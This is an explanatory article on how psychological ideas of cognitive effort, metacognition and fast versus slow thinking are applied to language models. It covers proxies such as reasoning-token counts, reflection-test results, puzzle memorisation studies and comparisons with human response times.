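# Measures of cognitive effort and metacognition in language models

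## Effort and metacognition in psychology, and how a language model computes

Researchers now apply two ideas from psychology, cognitive effort and metacognition, to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Cognitive effort is the mental work a person puts into a task. Metacognition is monitoring one's own cognitive processes and using the result to control them, as when a reader notices that they have not understood a page and rereads it. Researchers cannot observe either one directly, in people or in models, so they measure a proxy, something observable that stands in for it. Psychologists use pupil width as a proxy for effort. For language models, the most common proxy is the amount of text a model writes before it answers. Others include the confidence a model states and patterns in its internal numbers.

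### Fast and slow thinking

Much of the borrowed vocabulary comes from dual-process theory, the view that human thought has a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the theory in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which calls the fast kind System 1 and the slow kind System 2. Recognizing anger in a friend's face is an example of System 1, because it takes no noticeable time and most people can't stop themselves from doing it. Multiplying 81 by 17 mentally uses System 2. Most people have to break the problem up, for example by working out that 80 times 17 is 1,360 and holding that number in memory while they add another 17.

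Some psychologists doubt that human thinking divides neatly into two systems, and the labels have spread in machine learning without an agreed way of applying them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a handbook for engineers, classes modern language models as System 2 because they produce text one piece at a time. It reserves "System 1" for smaller programs that return a decision, such as whether an email is spam, in one step or a few. By this definition, a chatbot that instantly answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France is using System 2, although Kahneman used that term for slow, deliberate thought.

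### Effort as a cost

Slow thinking feels like work, and people try to do less of it. *Wagers for work* compares the pleasure of having dinner with friends to the chore of calculating how to split the bill, and treats mental effort as a burden that a reward may have to offset.

Psychologists can observe people avoiding mental effort by offering them a choice of tasks. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports an experiment in which 811 participants chose between two cues. Each cue led to simple judgments about numbers, sometimes about whether a number was odd or even and sometimes about its size. The type of judgment switched only 10% of the time with the easy cue and more often with the hard one. Participants chose the easy cue 65% of the time. They got 95% of the judgments right with the easy cue and 93% with the hard one, so fear of mistakes probably explains little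 of the preference. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* measured how much reward people would give up to avoid effort, using the n-back, a memory task in which a person says whether the current item matches the one shown n steps earlier. People gave up substantial rewards to avoid the harder versions, and they would give up more as n increased.

How much effort people put into a task depends partly on what they stand to gain. In *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, people chose a film to watch. They put in very little effort when every film was attractive, and more when the options were less appealing and a good one was worth finding. Effort, which is a person's response to a task, therefore has to be distinguished from demand, which is a property of the task itself.

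The oldest measure of effort is response time. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word, which may itself name a different colour. They answer more slowly when the word and ink conflict. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes this delay as perhaps the defining result of the task, and also notes that people who can choose between two versions of the task avoid the one with more conflicts.

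Pupil size is the usual bodily measure of mental effort. Kahneman once suggested that readers watch their pupils widen in a mirror while they try a problem such as 81 times 17. *A closer look at cognitive control* describes a classic experiment by Kahneman and Jackson Beatty in which people memorised strings of three to seven digits. Their pupils widened most for seven digits and least for three. The brain's arousal system links pupil size to effort. Activity in the locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells that releases noradrenaline, closely tracks pupil diameter. *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks* (van der Wel and van Steenbergen, 2018) reviewed the studies that followed. In one of them, a classification program distinguished high from low mental load with up to 75% accuracy using the pupil alone, compared with 80% using recordings of the brain's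 electrical activity.

### Monitoring and control

The standard picture of metacognition comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, and has two levels. The object level is the thinking itself, such as memorising a word. The meta level contains a model of the object level, such as a running estimate of how well the memorising is going. The object level has no model of the meta level. In monitoring, information passes from the object level to the meta level and updates the model. In control, information passes from the meta level to the object level and starts, continues or stops some activity there. Control yields no information by itself, so a system that controls its own thinking also needs monitoring.

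Before a student starts studying for a vocabulary exam, she decides how well she needs to know each word today to still know it on exam day. Nelson and Narens call this target the norm of study. She studies a word and then estimates how likely she is to recall it later. Psychologists call this estimate a judgment of learning, and making it is an act of monitoring. She exercises control when she uses the estimate to decide what to do next. If it falls short of the norm, she keeps studying the word, perhaps with a different method. Once it reaches the norm, she moves on to the next word.

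The model shows how good control can fail because of bad monitoring. Nelson and a colleague told college students to study each item until they were sure they would recall everything on the test, but the students recalled only 49%. Overconfident estimates would produce this result, although Nelson and Narens note that motivation also needs study. A student who wants to go home may stop studying early even if she doesn't expect to recall everything.

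Experiments usually measure monitoring with a rating and control with a choice. Ingendahl and Undorf (2026), in *Are restudy decisions reactively altered by judgments of learning?*, showed people pairs of words for six seconds each. While a pair was on the screen, one group moved a slider from 0 to 100 to give the probability of recalling it. Everyone then answered yes or no to whether they would like to study the pair again. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices*, used a similar procedure with 33 participants and 64 unrelated word pairs. They calculated gamma, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. Gamma was 0.23 between ratings and later recall, and −0.56 between ratings and the choice to restudy, which means that people tended to choose to restudy the pairs they had rated low. The ratings predicted recall rather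 weakly and restudy choices much better.

Nelson and Narens treat a person's report of their own mental processes as behaviour to be explained, and do not assume that it is accurate. They compare introspection to a telescope. An early astronomer might take the view through the lens as the truth, whereas a specialist in optics studies the telescope to find out what it shows correctly and what it distorts. Nelson and Narens take the specialist's attitude, which is also sensible towards a language model that writes that it is 90% sure.

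Researchers disagree about what metacognition means in language models. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that researchers often use the word for any case in which a model reviews and revises its own output. Others reserve it for a model's ability to evaluate its competence from its internal representations. Revising a draft would not by itself count as metacognition for Nelson and Narens, since a model could follow an instruction to check its work without any information about how the work had gone.

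### What happens when a model writes a word

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose internal design is public. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, for example, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. It turns each token of the text so far into a list of 2,880 numbers and passes these lists through 36 layers in sequence. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a further step transforms each list separately. The numbers the model computes for each token at each layer are called activations.

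After the last layer the model calculates a score z for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here p(i) is the next-token probability of token i, meaning the probability that it comes next, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next one.

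Researchers mostly work with the natural logarithm of a token's probability, called its log-probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has −4.61. Values closer to zero mean that the model assigned the token a higher probability. Logarithms are convenient because the log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Multiplying the probabilities themselves would produce extremely small numbers.

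A language model has little room to do more computation on a harder token. In a standard transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, every token goes through the same number of layers regardless of difficulty (Mohammed, 2026, *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers*). When a 36-layer model writes 500 tokens, it makes 500 passes through 36 layers, or 18,000 layer computations, whether the tokens are a shopping list or an attempt at an open problem in mathematics.

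Gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets, but uses only about 5.1 billion of them for any one token. Each layer contains 128 alternative blocks, and a small router always chooses four of them for each token. A difficult token may go to different blocks from an easy one, but not to more of them.

The amount of computation per token is nearly but not exactly constant, because attention takes more work as the text gets longer. *Visual Enhanced Depth Scaling for Multimodal Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes this for the standard design, in which every layer applies attention over all the tokens. In gpt-oss-120b, these layers alternate with layers that look only at a window of 128 tokens, which limits the growth. In both designs the extra work depends on the length of the text, so reading a hard question takes as much computation as reading an easy one with the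 same number of tokens.

Some models vary the amount of computation they use for each token. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) lists several, including FlexiDepth, which adds a router to an already trained model and uses fewer layers for repetitive or formulaic tokens than for uncertain ones. Mohammed's own design, which has a gate between layers, skipped 14% to 23% of the layer operations on two collections of text and lost less than half a percent in quality. Other models repeat the same block of layers a variable number of times. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes one that stopped processing each token once further repetition changed little. It needed 4.94 repetitions on average to match the quality of a fixed eight.

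For a standard model, though, extra computation on a question comes mainly from extra tokens. In the earlier example of 81 times 17, a model that writes only the answer has a handful of passes in which to find it. If it first writes that 80 times 17 is 1,360, and that another 17 makes 1,377, it gets perhaps thirty passes. The model can also use the 1,360 in later steps, much as a person would with pencil and paper, because every token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass.

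### Reasoning models and effort settings

Reasoning models are language models that developers train to write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before answering. The length of the trace is counted in reasoning tokens. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka credits OpenAI's o1 with popularising the idea. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and published details of a training method. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reasoning models are now a standard part of new releases.

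Most of these models have an effort setting, which lets users ask for more or less reasoning. OpenAI's developer guide lists values from "none" to "max", although not every model accepts all of them, and describes the setting as guidance on "how much to think". The models may produce anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem, and they use fewer on simple tasks than on complex ones at the same setting. Customers pay for these tokens but cannot read them. OpenAI also sells a separate "pro" mode, which performs more model work on a question at any given effort setting, so the setting alone does not determine how much computation an answer receives.

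Users of the gpt-oss models, whose reasoning traces are open to inspection, set the effort level by putting a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the instructions. OpenAI trained the models to respond to this line, and at the low setting they write shorter traces on average. The effect on accuracy can be large. On the 2025 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, gpt-oss-120b without tools scored 50.4% at the low setting, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, its score rose only from 85.9% at low to 90.0% at high, because a longer trace helps less when the answer depends on knowing a fact.

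### Reading and changing activations

Token counts describe what a model writes. To study what happens inside it, researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the model's activations. They might record the activations at one layer while the model processes true and false statements, then look for a weighted sum of those numbers that separates the two groups. For gpt-oss-120b, such a probe would need 2,880 weights and a threshold. If it works on new statements, the activations contain information about truth, or about something correlated with truth in the examples. This does not show that the model uses the information.

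Activation steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations influences its behaviour. Researchers add a vector, a list of numbers of the same length as the activations, while the model is running and see how its behaviour changes. They often obtain the vector by subtracting the average activations for one kind of text from those for another. If adding the "true" direction makes a model more likely to endorse a statement, the direction has some causal influence on the answer, although adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will disrupt a model.

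### What a proxy has to do

A proxy must vary with the thing it stands for and not for other reasons. Pupil size meets the first requirement fairly well. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen found that pupils generally widen as tasks get harder, whether people have to keep updating what they hold in memory, switch between tasks or suppress an automatic response.

Pupil size changes for reasons other than effort, so experiments that use it need careful controls. Pupils respond to light, so an experimenter has to match the brightness of the easy and hard displays. Pupil size also differs with age, which complicates comparisons between people. Unpleasant pictures widen the pupil too, probably because they are arousing. In tasks where people press a button on some trials and hold back on others, the pupil widens more when they press, even though holding back is the part that requires self-control.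 The movement itself may cause the extra widening. Response time is also ambiguous, because a person may be slow when the problem is hard or when she is being careful.

Even a perfectly controlled experiment may not establish whether pupil size reflects effort or only demand, since effort and demand usually rise together. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen warn of circular reasoning here, using the Stroop task as an example. A long delay on the conflicting words could mean either that those words required effort or that the person put in too little. Someone who infers effort from the delay alone could use the same delay to support either explanation.

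One solution is to test whether a wider pupil goes with better performance in the same person under the same conditions. If it does, pupil size probably reflects something the person contributes. In a task where people must look away from a target that appears on a screen, larger dilation beforehand went with faster eye movements. Comparisons between people are less clear. In one study, the more intelligent participants had smaller dilations and made fewer arithmetic errors, as if they needed less effort. In another, on reasoning by analogy, the more intelligent participants had larger dilations and also did better.

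Psychologists can also make a task so hard that people give up, at which point effort should fall even as demand keeps rising. When people memorise longer and longer strings of digits, their pupils stop widening at about nine digits in one study and thirteen in another, then begin to narrow, as a measure of effort should. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen conclude that pupil size is an indirect index of effort, usable only in well-controlled conditions.

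The same questions apply to a count of reasoning tokens. The count can rise because a problem needs more steps, because the user has changed a setting, or because the model has a wordy style. Two models may also split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. If effort means resources used in pursuit of a goal, as it does for van der Wel and van Steenbergen, some tokens may not count as effort. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 12.9% on a difficult set of health conversations at the medium setting and 10.8% at the high setting, where its traces are longer on average.

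Measuring can also change what is being measured. In Liu and colleagues' word-pair experiment, people who had to rate their learning asked to restudy 48% of the pairs, compared with 40% for people who were not asked for ratings. They also remembered slightly less (41% compared with 45%). Asking a language model for its confidence can interfere in a similar way, because the request and the model's reply become part of the input to every later pass. To find out what the model would have answered without this interference, a researcher has to ask for its confidence after the answer or in a separate copy of the conversation.

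## Reflection tests and the labels System 1 and System 2

In 2005 the psychologist Shane Frederick published the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short problems that look easier than they are. In the best known of them, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball. The question is what the ball costs. Many people immediately think of 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025), in *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, print the algebra, with x for the price of the ball:

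x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents. The other two problems also have a tempting wrong answer. If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, 100 machines also need five minutes to make 100 widgets, though "100 minutes" comes to mind first. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, it covers half the lake on day 47, not day 24.

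Psychologists use the test to separate intuition from deliberation because its wrong answers are predictable. Someone who is merely bad at arithmetic could give any number, whereas "10 cents" suggests that the person accepted the first idea they had. The sums are easy enough that most adults who checked this answer would see that it is wrong. *Illusions of reflection* (2025), which tested whether language models could write new problems of this kind, required each problem to have a wrong answer that seems obvious and a single correct answer that a person can reach by reflecting.

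Even for people, an answer is an imperfect guide to the thinking behind it. Someone may think hard and still set up the equation wrongly, and someone who already knows the puzzle can say "5 cents" without thinking. Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, gave a later version of the test to 471 British and American adults and asked which problems they had seen before. People gave the tempting answer to 34% of the problems that were new to them and 16% of those they recognised. Some of that gap may exist because people who like puzzles are better at them and more likely to have seen them.

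### Intuitive errors in successive GPT models

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, 150 problems of this kind, which were 50 versions of each of Frederick's three problems. For comparison, 455 people each answered a few. The models are now long out of date, but later work on the subject still starts from this study.

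| | Tempting answer | Correct answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 21% | 15% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| People | 55% | 38% | 7% |

The earliest models rarely gave the intuitive but wrong answer because they hardly understood the questions. GPT-1, for example, answered a question about a growing colony of bats with "a lot". A model has to understand a question fairly well before it can make the intuitive error, so the rise in these errors up to GPT-3-davinci-003 was a sign of progress. The errors mostly disappeared with ChatGPT.

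Hagendorff and colleagues also tested questions that need no mathematics. One asked which famous artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. The tempting reply, "Antoni Gaudí", overlooks that the church is in Barcelona. When a model gave this reply, the researchers asked it separately where the church was, and counted the reply as intuitive only if the model answered correctly. GPT-3-davinci-003 gave intuitive replies to 72% of these questions. ChatGPT-3.5 answered 74% correctly, and ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly.

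Unlike their predecessors, the ChatGPT models also usually wrote out some reasoning before answering, without being told to. To test whether this explained their success, Hagendorff and colleagues made the older model write out reasoning and stopped the newer ones from doing so. When they added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the prompt, GPT-3-davinci-003 gave the tempting answer 29% of the time instead of 80%. Its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because it often set up the algebra badly. When they told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer and no explanation, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before. ChatGPT-4 fell from 95% correct to 88%, and its tempting answers rose from 0% to 10%.

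Written reasoning therefore helped the weaker model avoid the trap, but ChatGPT-4 could solve most of the problems without it. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the ChatGPT models had well-developed intuitions. They class any answer given without written reasoning as System 1 because, they argue, a model produces each word automatically and has no internal memory in which to reconsider. The label thus follows from how the model works. Psychologists infer System 1 in people from the wrong answer, but an immediate right answer from ChatGPT-4 also counts as System 1, so the test score no longer helps distinguish the two systems.

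### Had the models seen the puzzles?

The bat-and-ball problem appears many times in the data of models trained on much of the internet, so Hagendorff and colleagues wrote new versions. In one example from an earlier version of their study, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40 cents.

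The answer to a bat-and-ball problem is always the total minus the stated difference, divided by two, whatever the objects and prices. For doubling problems like the lily pads, it is the number of days minus one, and for the machine problems it is the time given in the question. A model can learn such rules quickly from solved examples placed before each problem. GPT-3-davinci-003 went from 2% to 92% correct on the machine problems after two examples, and from 12% to 92% on the doubling problems after seven. It learned the bat-and-ball problems more slowly, reaching 78% after 30 examples.

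Nighojkar and colleagues object that the 150 problems are nearly identical copies of three famous ones. When they asked GPT-4o about the bat-and-ball problem, it gave the solution and explained what psychologists conclude from people's mistakes. Hagendorff and colleagues had acknowledged that some models might be solving the problems from memory, but thought this less likely for questions like the one about the Sagrada Família, which don't share a solution method.

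A sharper test is to change a famous puzzle so that the famous answer becomes wrong. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this with 97 well-known puzzles in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, making each one trivial with as few changes as possible. One original has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They cannot, and the proof takes some thought. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, which leaves every chameleon maroon.

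Every model did worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% on the originals to 19.6%. Reasoning models fell less. OpenAI's o1 dropped from 86.7% to 59.8%, and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. Of o1's 97 answers to the easy puzzles, 22 were wrong because they reproduced the solution to the original almost exactly.

The models could often do the reasoning when the wording did not resemble the famous puzzle. Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with new settings. For example, the chameleons became football fans who change teams. All nine models did better on the rewritten puzzles. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59% and o3 from 75% to 80%. Even before the rewrite, o3 had done no worse on these 64 easy puzzles than on the originals, so the problem was already shrinking in the best model of the time.

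*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found a similar drop when 11 models attempted 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Prompting the models to think in a structured way reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

People and language models make opposite mistakes on riddles. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compares their answers to 30 riddles and to altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, simply because Monday is three days after Friday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones.

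Fascendini and colleagues also tested memorization directly by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Models that had memorized a riddle were more likely to solve it and less likely to solve its altered version. All nine models ran without extended reasoning, so the experiment does not show how they would have done with it.

These results complicate the use of trick questions to detect System 1. The bat-and-ball problem detects people who stop too early, whereas an altered puzzle detects a model that produces an elaborate argument it has in effect memorised. On the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it adapted the proof for the original puzzle and never showed how the chameleons could do it. Its output looks deliberate, but recall explains this approach better than reflection does.

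Memory probably does not explain all of the models' success on reflection tests, though. Weatherhead and colleagues assembled four new problems for which no data on human answers existed when the models were trained. People gave the tempting wrong answer 41% of the time and the right one 36% of the time. The researchers then told each model to answer as a particular person, with a stated age, personality and tendency to reflect. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extended reasoning, answered every problem correctly for every person it played, including the unreflective ones. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 2,400 answers, half with reasoning off and half with reasoning on high, and only one was the tempting wrong answer.

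Some other models did make intuitive errors in these roles, mainly when they reasoned first. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting answer 17.3% of the time with reasoning on and 2.3% with it off, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did so 12.7% and 1.1% of the time. This may be because the models used the extra text to work out what an unreflective person would say, though the study did not test this explanation. If so, slow reasoning produced the answers that psychologists take as evidence of fast thinking. The models' scores on the old and new tests also correlated at 0.88 or more, compared with 0.36 in people, as if each model had applied one general rule about whether the person it was playing falls for tricks.

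### From answers to whole systems

In Frederick's test, the distinction between intuition and deliberation applies to single answers, but machine learning researchers increasingly apply it to whole systems. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, helped start this trend in a 2019 lecture at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. He described the neural networks of the time as good at System 1 tasks such as perception, and proposed research towards System 2 abilities such as step-by-step reasoning and coping with unfamiliar situations.

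Six years later, some researchers thought the change was under way. In *From System 1 to System 2*, a survey of reasoning models, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare ordinary models such as GPT-4o to System 1 because they respond quickly and lack step-by-step analysis. They describe OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as designed to emulate System 2. They point to the alternative approaches, checks of earlier steps, and phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on" in these models' output.

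Others divide the two systems differently. Roitman puts every model that writes token by token in System 2. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "System-1 model" for a program that reads a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each in a single pass, without writing any text. Jev, one of the best of these programs, got 72.6% right on 87 kinds of decision, such as whether a message is a phishing attempt. GPT-6 Luna, a fast language model, got 71.2% with its reasoning off, and Claude Opus 5.5, which always reasons, got 81.1% at about 70 times the cost of a fast language model. The comparison is useful to someone choosing a program, and would be just as useful with the groups called "single-pass" and "reasoning".

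Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, tried to train the two styles into the same model. They built a set of 2,000 questions based on ten mental shortcuts from Kahneman's book, each with an intuitive and a deliberate answer. To a question about whether a fasting diet works, the intuitive answer is that it obviously does, because celebrities swear by it. The deliberate answer brings up scientific evidence and individual health. GPT-4o wrote most of the material, and an expert reviewed and edited about a fifth of it. The researchers then trained one copy of Llama 3, a small open model, to prefer the intuitive answers and another to prefer the deliberate ones. These are its scores with the better known of the two training methods they used:

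| Benchmark | Type | Before training | Intuitive style | Deliberate style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub | Arithmetic | 82.5% | 80.8% | 89.9% |
| SingleEq | Arithmetic | 90.7% | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | 78.5% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| Last letters | Symbolic | 84.0% | 83.8% | 86.2% |
| Coin flip | Symbolic | 94.2% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| CSQA | Common sense | 71.4% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| StrategyQA | Common sense | 67.6% | 68.2% | 60.9% |

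Ziabari and colleagues conclude that deliberation is better for arithmetic and symbols, and intuition for common sense. The evidence is fairly good for arithmetic but much weaker for common sense, because the intuitive style improved those scores by at most 1.4 points over the untrained Llama. The deliberate style did lose almost seven points on StrategyQA with one training method, but only 0.2 with the other, so the larger loss may have more to do with the method than with deliberation.

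It is also doubtful that the two copies learned fast and slow thinking. Longer answers often seem better to readers, so the researchers adjusted the training answers to nearly equal length, 82 tokens on average for the intuitive ones and 84 for the deliberate ones. A "fast" example therefore took about as many passes through the network as a "slow" one. One of the intuitive answers explains at some length that the speaker compares prices automatically. The training taught Llama to write like someone who relies on intuition or like someone who weighs evidence, and these styles affected its arithmetic. The copy trained on deliberate answers also used more words such as "might" and "possibly", and assigned lower probabilities to the tokens it wrote.

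### Do people have two systems?

Psychologists disagree about whether the distinction holds even for human thought. They usually describe System 1 as fast, effortless, unconscious and involuntary, and System 2 as the opposite. In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued that nobody had shown that each system's features occur together. David Melnikoff and John Bargh made a similar case in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). An experienced typist, for example, starts typing on purpose and can stop at will, but finds the keys quickly and without attending to them, so typing would be partly System 2 and partly System 1. Four features with two values each allow 16 combinations, and a two-system theory requires most thinking to fall into two of them.

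Another problem is explaining what triggers System 2. On a common account, System 1 answers by default and System 2 intervenes when something is wrong. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, summarise the objection that noticing a problem already takes some analysis, so the analytic process would have to be running before it could be triggered. Running both systems all the time would avoid this, but would waste the effort that System 1 is supposed to save. In 2008, Wim De Neys and Tamara Glumicic proposed a compromise in which a shallow monitoring process is always on and a deeper process starts only when the monitor detects a conflict.

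De Neys has since questioned whether people need System 2 at all to answer a trick question correctly. He and his colleagues asked people to answer such problems within a few seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which leaves little capacity for deliberation. The participants then answered again with as much time as they liked. Many of those who were right the second time had already been right the first time. De Neys has more recently proposed that a problem can trigger several intuitions at once, including a correct one, and that people deliberate when two of them are about equally strong. Deliberation can then start without any prior analysis, since it requires only a measure of how closely the intuitions compete. On this view, ChatGPT-4's 88% without written reasoning would be unsurprising.

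Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, two of the main defenders of dual-process theory, replied to the earlier critics in 2013. They agreed that the long lists of features do not always occur together, and said that most of the features are typical rather than defining. They based the distinction on working memory, the small store in which people keep information while using it. Type 2 thinking, as they prefer to call it, requires working memory and lets people reason about imagined situations without confusing them with the real one. Type 1 thinking needs no working memory and runs by itself once something triggers it. The definition does not include speed or accuracy, so a fast answer can be right and a slow one can be biased.

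This reply defends the theory against the typist example, but it makes the theory less useful for classifying an answer by how long it took. Ashton and Franklin also mention that hard tasks may take longer because they need more processing of the same kind. They warn researchers in other fields that psychology gives no scientific support to an algorithm with a System 1 and a System 2, and that such an algorithm has to be justified by how well it works.

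### Which features a reasoning model has

A reasoning model has some of the features traditionally attributed to System 2. It is slower than a model that answers at once. It works serially, since each token depends on those before it, although an ordinary chatbot does too. It also writes out intermediate steps, which may or may not record how it reached the answer. None of this requires a second system. The same layers produce these steps and the final answer, so "more processing of the same kind" describes a reasoning model fairly well.

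It is harder to show that the model's reasoning is effortful. People will give up rewards to avoid mental effort. A long trace costs the user money and uses the company's electricity, but none of the studies above tested whether a model would avoid a hard task if it could choose an easy one. Reasoning models also tend to write too much about simple questions, which does not look like avoiding effort.

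It is also unclear whether the reasoning is voluntary. Often the user decides how much the model reasons, through the effort setting. Some newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 with its adaptive thinking, adjust the amount themselves, so something in the network has to determine how much reasoning a question needs. Psychologists face the same problem in explaining what starts System 2. De Neys's solution would also suit a machine, because a signal that rises when two answers are close could trigger more reasoning without anything like a decision to try harder.

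Working memory matters most because Evans and Stanovich make it the defining feature. A model's written text partly serves as working memory, since later passes can use earlier results, but it is uncertain whether it has similar limits. Malek and colleagues asked models to count how often certain words appeared in a long paragraph. DeepSeek's R1 scored 90% with one word to count and 35% with six. The drop could reflect a limit like that of working memory, but counting six words also takes more steps, and a small chance of error at each step would lower the score as well. OpenAI's o1 scored 95% with six words and failed only on much longer texts.

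Psychologists can test whether a person needs working memory for a problem by giving them something else to remember at the same time, such as De Neys's dots. The nearest equivalent for a model is to forbid it to write out any reasoning. ChatGPT-4 scored seven points lower on the reflection problems under this condition, so it needed written reasoning for very few of them. On competition mathematics, gpt-oss-120b did far worse with short reasoning traces than with long ones, so it depended heavily on written reasoning for those problems. By Evans and Stanovich's definition, "System 2" would therefore describe how a particular model solves a particular problem, and a single model could use both types of thinking in the same conversation.

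## Reasoning length compared with human response times

People take longer over harder problems, and reasoning models tend to write longer reasoning traces for them. Andrea Gregor de Varda, of Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory at MIT, and his colleagues compared the two in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in PNAS in November 2025. They found that the length of a model's trace predicted how long people took, both across individual problems and across kinds of problem. PNAS later published three letters disputing the interpretation of this result, with replies, and other researchers have since repeated the comparison with different models and tasks.

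### Comparing problems and comparing tasks

De Varda and colleagues gave people and DeepSeek's R1 the same problems, timed the people to the millisecond, and counted R1's reasoning tokens. They did not time the model because, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, its processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort it puts into a problem.

The study used seven tasks. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, took over six of them and ran R1 again:

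| Task | What the solver does | Problems | People | People correct | R1 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric arithmetic | Calculates with digits | 84 | 60 for both formats | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Verbal arithmetic | Calculates with numbers in words | 84 | 60 for both formats | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Syllogisms | Reasons from premises such as "all A are B" | 32 | 24 | 84.6% | 100.0% |
| Logic | Judges whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 | 83.9% | 100.0% |
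| Relational reasoning | Combines comparisons, such as A > B and B > C | 84 | 310 | 72.1% | 94.2% |
| Intuitive reasoning | Judges causes in short stories | 144 | 58 | 81.6% | 88.9% |

The seventh task comes from ARC, a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid.

De Varda and colleagues made two comparisons, one between the problems within a task and one between the averages of whole tasks. An example with invented numbers shows how different the results can be:

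| Task | People's times | Model's tokens | Correlation within the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2, 3 and 4 seconds | 150, 100 and 200 | 0.5 |
| Syllogisms | 10, 15 and 20 seconds | 500, 400 and 600 | 0.5 |
| Grid puzzles | 40, 60 and 80 seconds | 3,000, 2,000 and 4,000 | 0.5 |

In each task, the model writes least for the medium-difficulty problem, so token counts match human response times only moderately within tasks. On average, people take 3 seconds and the model writes 150 tokens for arithmetic, compared with 15 seconds and 500 tokens for syllogisms, and 60 seconds and 3,000 tokens for grid puzzles. These three pairs of averages correlate at 0.996, but they hide the mismatches on individual problems.

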